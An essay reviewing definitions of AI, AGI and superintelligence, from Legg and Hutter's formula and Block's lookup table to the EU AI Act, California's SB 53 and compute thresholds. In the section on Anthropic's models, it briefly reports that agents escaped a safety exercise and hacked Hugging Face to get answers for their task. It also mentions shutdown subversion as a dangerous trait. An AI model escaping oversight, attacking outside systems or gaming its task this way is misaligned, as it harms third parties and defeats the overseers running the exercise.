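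Newell and Simon presented this as a hypothesis about what produces intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a passage in which they describe intelligent action as behaviour that serves the system's ends and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. If the hypothesis were used as a definition, it would be hard to apply to neural networks. A language model might not count as intelligent, because its knowledge is in billions of numerical weights rather than readable expressions. But the computer running the model manipulates symbols constantly, and at that level every program would count, including a simple payroll program.

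Some definitions use the brain as the standard. When Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, he required a system to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and to be usable wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Applying this definition requires knowing the brain's speed, but estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^25 FLOP/s. The definition would also exclude a system that did every job with a thousandth of the brain's computation, which seems wrong.

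### Definitions that name only performance

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for any system, whether silicon or biological neurons. They treat intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer can simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a perfect result adds about 0.001 to the score in a 10-bit environment and about 0.000001 in a 20-bit one.

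These weights favour breadth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program learns something in almost every environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

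Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the language used to describe the environments, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the argument for giving simple ones more weight. The formula is still useful as an ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as an increase in this hypothetical score.

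Legg and Hutter's measure also ignores speed. The agent and the environment take turns with no time limit, so an agent that takes a million years over each move scores as high as one that makes the same moves in a second each. The agent with the highest possible score, a mathematical ideal named AIXI, could not run on any computer.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions and recommended judging a system by its capabilities and not by the processes behind them. Their own scheme covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but does not require physical ones. It rates what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use:

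| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles compare the system only with people who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at Level 1. They admit that nobody can assign levels unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which did not exist at the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their scheme, still describes the distance between AI systems and human cognitive abilities as unclear, and proposes a framework for testing those abilities.

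*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific definition, in which AGI must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, compared with 27% for GPT-4. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

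No ability can earn more than 10%, so a system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did. The equal weights are also open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the underlying theory of human abilities is independent of AI, but the choice of weights is not. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) stresses that a person with an extreme weakness in one ability is usually seriously impaired, and compares models using different kinds of average. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory would reduce its total from 57% to zero.

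Legg and Hutter had already objected to giving machines human intelligence tests. These tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering typical test questions, which is safe to assume about people but not about computers. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk that a machine could pass with such programs by describing kinds of task instead of fixing a list of questions, so testers can keep writing new ones.

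### Definitions that limit resources

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a goal for AI. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. For example, a chess computer with two minutes per move can't examine every possible game, but its program is bounded-optimal if it uses those two minutes as well as any program could.

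Bounded optimality is a good standard for programmers and applies to hardware made of any material, but it is a poor definition of human-level or superhuman AI. It compares a program with the best one its machine could run, and does not measure the ability of the whole system. A thermostat could be bounded-optimal, while a supercomputer that outperforms every scientist would not be if a better program existed for it.

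Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. Under this definition, a program that has stored the best move for every position in noughts and crosses is not intelligent, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs. AIXI is not intelligent either, because it is defined as having unlimited computing power, although it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's scale.

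François Chollet's 2019 definition concerns a different resource, experience. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how unfamiliar the tasks are. AlphaStar trained on more StarCraft than anyone could play in a lifetime, so by this standard its skill at the game is little evidence of intelligence. A child who learns a new game in an afternoon does better by the same standard, even if AlphaStar would always beat the child at StarCraft.

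Legg and Hutter consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on computing resources in a definition of intelligence. If every real system has limited resources, they see no need for the definition to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They also point out that people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it takes. A rat that could learn and solve problems like a person would not seem more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

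A definition of AI should leave out computing power and memory, but it should limit how long the machine can take. A machine that needs a million years to answer a question isn't a substitute for a scientist, however good the answer is. A definition can exclude such a machine by setting deadlines, as Carlsmith does in his examples of tasks, or by testing speed, as Hendrycks and colleagues do for one of their ten abilities. An examiner can check whether a machine meets a deadline without knowing anything about its hardware.

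### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Its programmers list every sentence an interrogator could start with and write a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the interrogator could say next, and so on for an hour of conversation. The machine just finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

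Such a table would be enormous. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. The machine needs only one reply to each question, so the number of stored replies depends only on the interrogator's sentences:

| Questions | Length of conversation | Replies to the last question |
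|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 10^15 |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 10^30 |
| 3 | 4 minutes | 10^45 |
| 6 | 7 minutes | 10^90 |
| 50 | 1 hour | 10^750 |

At 100 bytes per reply, the table for one question would take up 10^17 bytes, a thousand times the memory needed to store one byte for each synapse in the brain. At one bit per atom, the table for three questions would need about 0.6% of the atoms in the Earth, and the table for six would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains.

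In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses these physical limits to defend Turing's test. To reconcile Block's argument with the strong impression that a machine that passed would be intelligent, he treats passing as statistical evidence instead of logical proof. Suppose a machine could store 10^80 replies and the interrogator chose six questions at random. The machine would have a stored reply for only one in ten billion of the possible conversations, so a good answer would almost certainly show that it was doing more than looking up replies.

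Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, adds that a deadline for replies limits the length of the test such a machine could pass, even without a separate limit on memory. If the machine has ten seconds to reply, all its memory must lie within five light-seconds for a signal to get there and back in time. Even with one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10^-35 metres wide, which is far denser than physics allows, a sphere of that radius would hold only about 3 × 10^132 bits. With Block's figures, the full table would exceed this by the ninth question, less than 11 minutes into the conversation.

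Scott Aaronson instead argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that proving something uncomputable can't show that computers must fail a test of fixed length, because a finite lookup table could pass it. A sceptic would have to show that every successful program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, and nobody knows how to prove that. Aaronson also discusses the reply to Searle's Chinese room that a program small enough to exist, unlike the table, would need abstract concepts and ways of learning and reasoning. He finds this reply very interesting but declines to make program size a criterion for having a mind.

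McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether a lookup table that passed the test would really lack intelligence, rather than proposing a limit on the table's size. If researchers had built a working computer model of the human mind, he argues, another program could convert it into a table automatically, much as it could replace a procedure for multiplying single digits with a list of 100 products. The table would be an optimised version of the model, so anyone who credited the model with mental states would need a reason to deny them to the table.

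Block had anticipated the objection about his machine's size. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. Since that view is a claim about what a concept means, a logically possible machine is enough to refute it. He also objected to requiring that an intelligent system avoid exponential growth in the resources it needs. A smaller version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone that growth until the test is over. But if the system has to avoid it altogether, people might not qualify, because nobody knows whether human thought avoids exponential growth.

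Another reply, from *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Legg and Hutter accept that their measure would count the lookup table as intelligent, but say they don't care, because a machine that could solve a huge range of problems would be just as useful however it worked.

Block's argument succeeds against the view that thinking consists of performing well. It gives little reason to reject performance as a way of classifying real machines, since nobody could build the full lookup table. But a machine can pass a fixed test of 1,000 published questions with a table of only 1,000 answers, so a definition based on performance has to require that the questions be new.

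### The case for and against neutrality

The best reason to leave hardware and design out of a definition of AI is that forecasts then stay meaningful when techniques change. In 1998 Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He wrongly expected the software to come largely from neuroscience, but his forecast is still meaningful because his definition of superintelligence doesn't mention neuroscience. If he had predicted a computer with the brain's learning rules, the rise of transformers would have made the forecast much harder to judge.

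A hardware-neutral definition also leaves open which materials can support intelligence. Requiring AI to be made of silicon would exclude a culture of neurons, even one that did better science than any person. If intelligence were defined as biological, nothing a computer achieved could be evidence that chips can support it.

A common objection to neutral definitions is that they are vague. Morris and colleagues note that defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the term AGI too vague to guide policy and recommends watching for three dangerous capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes.

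This is a good argument for naming specific tasks, but not for naming hardware. All three capabilities can be described without mentioning hardware, since a cyberattack does the same damage whatever kind of machine plans it. The word "general" makes the definition vague, and adding "on a digital computer" would not fix that.

A more serious objection is that performance alone is a poor guide to how a system works and what risks it poses. Suppose a program and a culture of neurons got the same score on every test. A developer could copy the program onto thousands of machines within hours, run it faster on better chips, and save its exact state for inspection, whereas nobody can copy what a culture has learned. A definition that mentions only performance leaves out this difference, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning for the consequences.

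Researchers can describe a system's hardware without making it part of the definition, just as a doctor can record a patient's age without making it part of the diagnosis. Morris and colleagues write that future definitions of AGI might include measures of a system's internal processes, since better methods for examining the inside of AI models may eventually make such measures practical.

### Four difficult cases

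The table applies five of the definitions to an emulation of a well-educated adult's brain running at normal speed on a digital computer, to a present-day neuron culture, to a company staffed by people, and to the kind of AI team that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Some entries are judgments because nobody has run the tests.

| Definition | Emulated brain | Neuron culture | Company | Team of AI agents |
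|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | Would probably pass | Not allowed to play | Not allowed to play | Allowed to play |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Not smart enough | Permitted material, far too limited | Excluded | Permitted, but too narrow |
| Universal intelligence | Same score as the person | Probably low | Possibly high | Probably higher than one agent |
| Levels of AGI | Level 1 or 2 | Below Level 1 | Not AI | At least Level 1 |
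| Ten abilities | Close to 100% | Close to zero | High, except for speed | Depends on the agents |

An emulated brain's rating would depend heavily on which people it is compared with. It would score about 100% on the ten abilities, because the standard is a well-educated adult. But Morris and colleagues would compare its programming with that of programmers and its translations with those of translators. One person has few professional skills, so if the tasks covered many professions, the emulation might reach only Level 1, the same level as the chatbots of 2023.

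Block suspects that a computer simulating a person's neurons would not itself think, though he admits his argument is incomplete. In a footnote, he suggests that it matters whether the causal relations among the machine's states mirror those among a person's mental states. An emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, reproduces the brain's internal causes, so it might satisfy him.

*A neuron culture* is close to the case that worried Turing, because researchers can now turn skin cells into stem cells and grow neurons from them. Under most of the definitions, it rates low on performance, whatever it is made of. It could rate higher under Chollet's, because the cultures that Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues trained to find food needed few steps to learn. But that advantage disappears if the 4,000-hour search for a way to encode the signals counts as experience.

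Definitions of AI based only on performance can include a company, because they don't specify what makes a system artificial. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent can be anything, even a person pressing buttons, and a company's score doesn't fall if it takes a week over each answer. Morris and colleagues exclude companies by considering what does the work inside the system. They classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that passes small tasks to human workers, as general but "Non-AI". Their principle of ignoring processes therefore applies only after someone has checked that a machine does the work.

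Block shows why this check matters with the example of Jones, who knows little about chess but plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He appears brilliant, but all the skill is the grandmasters'. Likewise, when a company sells "AI" answers written by its staff, the skill is the staff's. Companies that use both people and AI agents are harder to classify, and a definition would need to include how much of the work the machines must do.

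*A team of AI agents* is entirely artificial, and Bostrom explicitly allows networks of computers. Unlike the scientific community, the team could hold a conversation, because one agent could speak for all of them. But the 10,000 agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof showed superhuman ability in mathematics, not in practically every field.

It is also unclear what to compare a team of AI agents with. The levels of AGI compare a system with individual people, so rating the whole team would set 10,000 agents against one mathematician. A developer could then raise a system's rating by buying more computing power, without improving the model. The definition can allow this, since the extra ability is real, but a rating is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the number of agents that worked on each task and how long they worked.

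## Definitions of AI in law

Researchers can test whether a system meets a definition after they build it, but a law meant to prevent harm has to apply earlier, because developers need to know their duties before they train or sell a model. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, legislating too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence could leave society exposed to serious risks.

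California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires state officials to consider practical criteria when they review its definitions. In the text CounselStack reproduces, these are whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Many research definitions fail the first criterion. For example, nobody can score a model on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* until the model exists. Laws therefore rely mostly on general wording that doesn't specify a technique, or on compute thresholds.

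### "Machine-based" systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It can keep learning after release but doesn't have to. The definition doesn't specify any algorithm or type of chip.

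Most of this wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. Its 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The 2023 revision, which the EU followed closely, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", which suits systems that learn goals from training data without anyone writing them down. The EU definition requires some autonomy, whereas the OECD definition says only that AI systems vary in autonomy.

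The American defence act for 2019 gives five definitions of AI, and a system has to meet only one of them. One covers an artificial system "developed in computer software, physical hardware, or other context" that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or learning. The phrase "or other context" means the definition does not limit what the system can be made of. Another covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, which arguably includes a thermostat.

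The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include quantum computers in the term "machine-based", as well as "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". The same passage is in the version that the European Commission (2025) published in February, before formally adopting the guidelines in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

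On this reading, the neuron culture that played Pong may have been an AI system. It responded to electrical pulses by moving a paddle in a virtual environment, and nobody controlled its output. Turing's rule that only digital computers could play his imitation game would have excluded it. Taken literally, the phrase about biological systems also covers human brains, since they provide computational capacity. Brains fall outside the definition only because the guidelines also require AI systems to be developed with machines and run on them.

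Ordinary software is harder to exclude. A spreadsheet that fits a straight line to past sales infers from its input how to generate a prediction, so it seems to meet the definition. The guidelines, however, exclude several kinds of program like this, including those that do basic data processing, use established statistical methods such as linear regression, or forecast by repeating an average.

Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The guidelines list search methods as AI techniques but exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, worked largely this way, so it might not be an AI system under EU law. The guidelines also treat long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, so the same mathematics could count as AI when it is new and stop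 counting once it is familiar. The Act's definition doesn't specify a technique, but officials still have to consider technique to keep the definition from covering almost all software.

Mistakes at this stage usually matter little, because the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, and most of its duties depend on what people use a system for. But a definition that covers both a spam filter and the most capable language model is too broad to single out the models that need special attention.

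### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly used training compute to identify those models. The EU has one threshold in the AI Act and a lower one in Commission guidelines on general-purpose models. California has one in SB 53.

| Training compute | Where it applies | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | A model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
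| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. |
| More than 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer must publish a transparency report when releasing it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. |

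GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Apertus, at 6.74 × 10^24, exceed only the lowest threshold. Grok 4 exceeds all three if the estimate of 5 × 10^26 is right.

SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a model of this size, and it counts integer as well as floating-point operations, as the National Law Review explains. A large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Its safety framework has to cover catastrophic risks, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Act requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks, but doesn't prescribe how safe a model must be. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

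A threshold also needs rules for what computation to count. The EU counts computation that improves a model before its release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Providers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's design, as outsiders do, and their estimates should be accurate to within 30%. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

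These differences can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^24 to generate training text with another model. The total exceeds the EU's higher threshold only if the synthetic data is counted, which raises it from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. These proportions are realistic, since a joint post by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates that synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute of Microsoft's phi-4.

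All the thresholds count a calculation with short numbers the same as one with long numbers. According to Nesov's comment in the backslashN thread, a Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast with one-byte numbers as with two-byte ones. A developer who switches to one-byte numbers could therefore reach a threshold in less than a quarter of the time on the same chips, even if the resulting model were no better.

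The thresholds are also less neutral about hardware than they look, because they assume digital arithmetic. It is unclear what would count as one operation on an analogue chip. A culture of neurons performs no floating-point operations, so it could be a machine-based system under the EU's definition but never reach 10^23 FLOP, however capable it became. This gap makes no practical difference while the most capable AI runs on GPUs and similar chips.

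The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training a model, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it can be compared between companies. They also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute. On this view, a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not predict what they can do.

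### What the count misses

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more training compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI's post describes several developments that have weakened the link between compute and capability.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A developer that pretrained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 10% for similar training would reach a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's higher threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that took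 about a fifth of the pretraining compute.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a student of a 10^26 FLOP model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, though the ratio may not hold for today's much larger models. Developers of leading models regularly distil them. Epoch AI notes that regulators typically count only the student's training, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

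Developers also train reward models, which judge a model's answers during reinforcement learning. These can take a lot of compute, which the usual count leaves out.

Longer reasoning, extra copies and tools such as web search can also make a model more capable after its release, and a count of computation that ends with training can't include these gains. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes Claude a much better programmer by connecting it to tools.

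Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. If they improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. At sixfold a year, it will take about 15 months. Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold regularly. SB 53 provides for yearly reviews, the first due by 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but these lead only to recommendations. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions directly, but the final version left that power out (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

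A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as developers increase their spending. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. If the threshold instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, they expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

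A moving threshold of this kind would keep the regulator's workload stable, but developers couldn't tell whether it covered them unless they knew how much compute their rivals had used, which is usually secret. It would also exempt a model once a competitor trained a bigger one, even though the first model would be as dangerous as before. SB 53 itself includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

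### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of its Claude models of that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Those models fell below the threshold in SB 53 and so were not frontier models under the Act, although some had advanced the frontier. This is the clearest test of a compute threshold so far. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, and Nesov suspects that the largest did. But the Act requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release the models below the threshold without one.

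According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic similarly argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models. He said regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, and that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

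Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 training operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October 2026 he wrote that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP that leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

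Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the second argument, since some leading models turned out to need less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP. The first argument is stronger, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million with H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price is falling. A revenue test like California's would exempt most such companies, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model, so whether to use one depends on how onerous the duties are. Publishing a report is a modest burden for a company that spends $14 million on one training run, but waiting months for a licence could ruin it.

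The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover most of the models that fell below 10^26. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models, 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is well above 10^25. But Anthropic said that many of its models took considerably less than 10^26, without saying how much less. And if algorithms keep improving three- to sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only one to two years of progress.

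The disclosure also shows how little outsiders can verify. Nesov's earlier guess was four times higher, which would have put the same models above California's threshold. An auditor with access to a company's records could verify much more, so the public can trust a compute threshold only if auditors have that access.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal to publish all progress in algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit it. Covert projects are easier if they need less compute than expected. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

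### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The act defines superintelligence by what a system can do instead of by a compute threshold. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

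This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, because the bill counts a system that only equals people as superintelligent. The summary doesn't specify which people the system must equal or on how many tasks, details that Morris and colleagues tried to supply with their percentiles. Existing models outperform most adults on many written tests, so a prosecutor could argue that they qualify, while a defence lawyer could point to everyday skills that they lack.

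Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders's office described the bill differently. In that description, the ban covers systems that *surpass* human intelligence and systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". These abilities are "precursor" traits, which bring a system under the ban before it is superintelligent. The official summary treats them less severely. Under it, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of superintelligence itself.

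It makes sense to cover precursors, because a ban that applied only to a finished superintelligence could come too late. But some of the precursor traits already exist. The agents that hacked Hugging Face carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, and many models that would not launch one unprompted could plan one if asked. This is the main criticism in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Supporters might reply that the bill should cover today's most dangerous systems, but then the word "superintelligence" misleads voters about the bill's scope.

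The penalties make precision more important. A person who violates the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. A developer also has to predict before training whether the ban will cover a model, and nobody can do that reliably from the model's compute or expected loss. The bill would pause advanced AI development until the new agency has set clear rules, so the agency might still choose a measurable substitute such as training compute.

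A narrower approach is to regulate recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. In November, Casar called a ban on it a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Developers can know in advance whether they are doing what such rules restrict. However, the governor's office describes the danger as a model that can design its successor "without human input". A company could have one engineer approve each step and claim to be exempt, so a workable law would have to specify how much of the work people must do.

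In an executive order of 29 September 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but the order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A spam filter that learns from examples is therefore "Super Intelligence" in an agency's documents, although it is clearly not what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

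### Combining thresholds and tests

A capability test is a more direct measure of what legislators care about than training compute is, and it works for any hardware. But testers can't run it until a model is at least partly trained, and the result depends on how well they use the model. For example, testers who don't give a model tools may miss what it can do with them.

Pretraining loss is a possible compromise. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Developers can predict loss before training and measure it during training, and unlike training compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

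Some legislators prefer to use spending as the measure. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.

| Test | Can developers apply it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wording such as "machine-based" | Yes | Usually | Covers ordinary software |
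| Training compute | Yes, roughly | With access to company records | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Spending | Yes, roughly | With access to accounts | Misses cheap models |
| Pretraining loss | By prediction only | If they can run the model on the same text | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability | No | With access to the model | Misses abilities that testers fail to elicit |

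Compute thresholds and capability tests work best together. A fairly low compute threshold should decide which developers must test their models, and the test results should decide what else they must do. The EU already combines the two to some extent. Providers can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. Anthropic's draft bill also has two stages. It would cover models above 10^25 FLOP, but the government could block one only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)).

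Under any such combination, a model below the threshold might never be tested. Epoch AI's post suggests regulating companies as well as individual models, which would cover some of these models. Once a company had trained one model above the threshold, it would have to test all its advanced models, including distilled ones and those trained with very little compute. The rule would still miss a new company that built a dangerous system from someone else's published weights. To cover that case, the authorities would need the power to test any model, regardless of its training compute.
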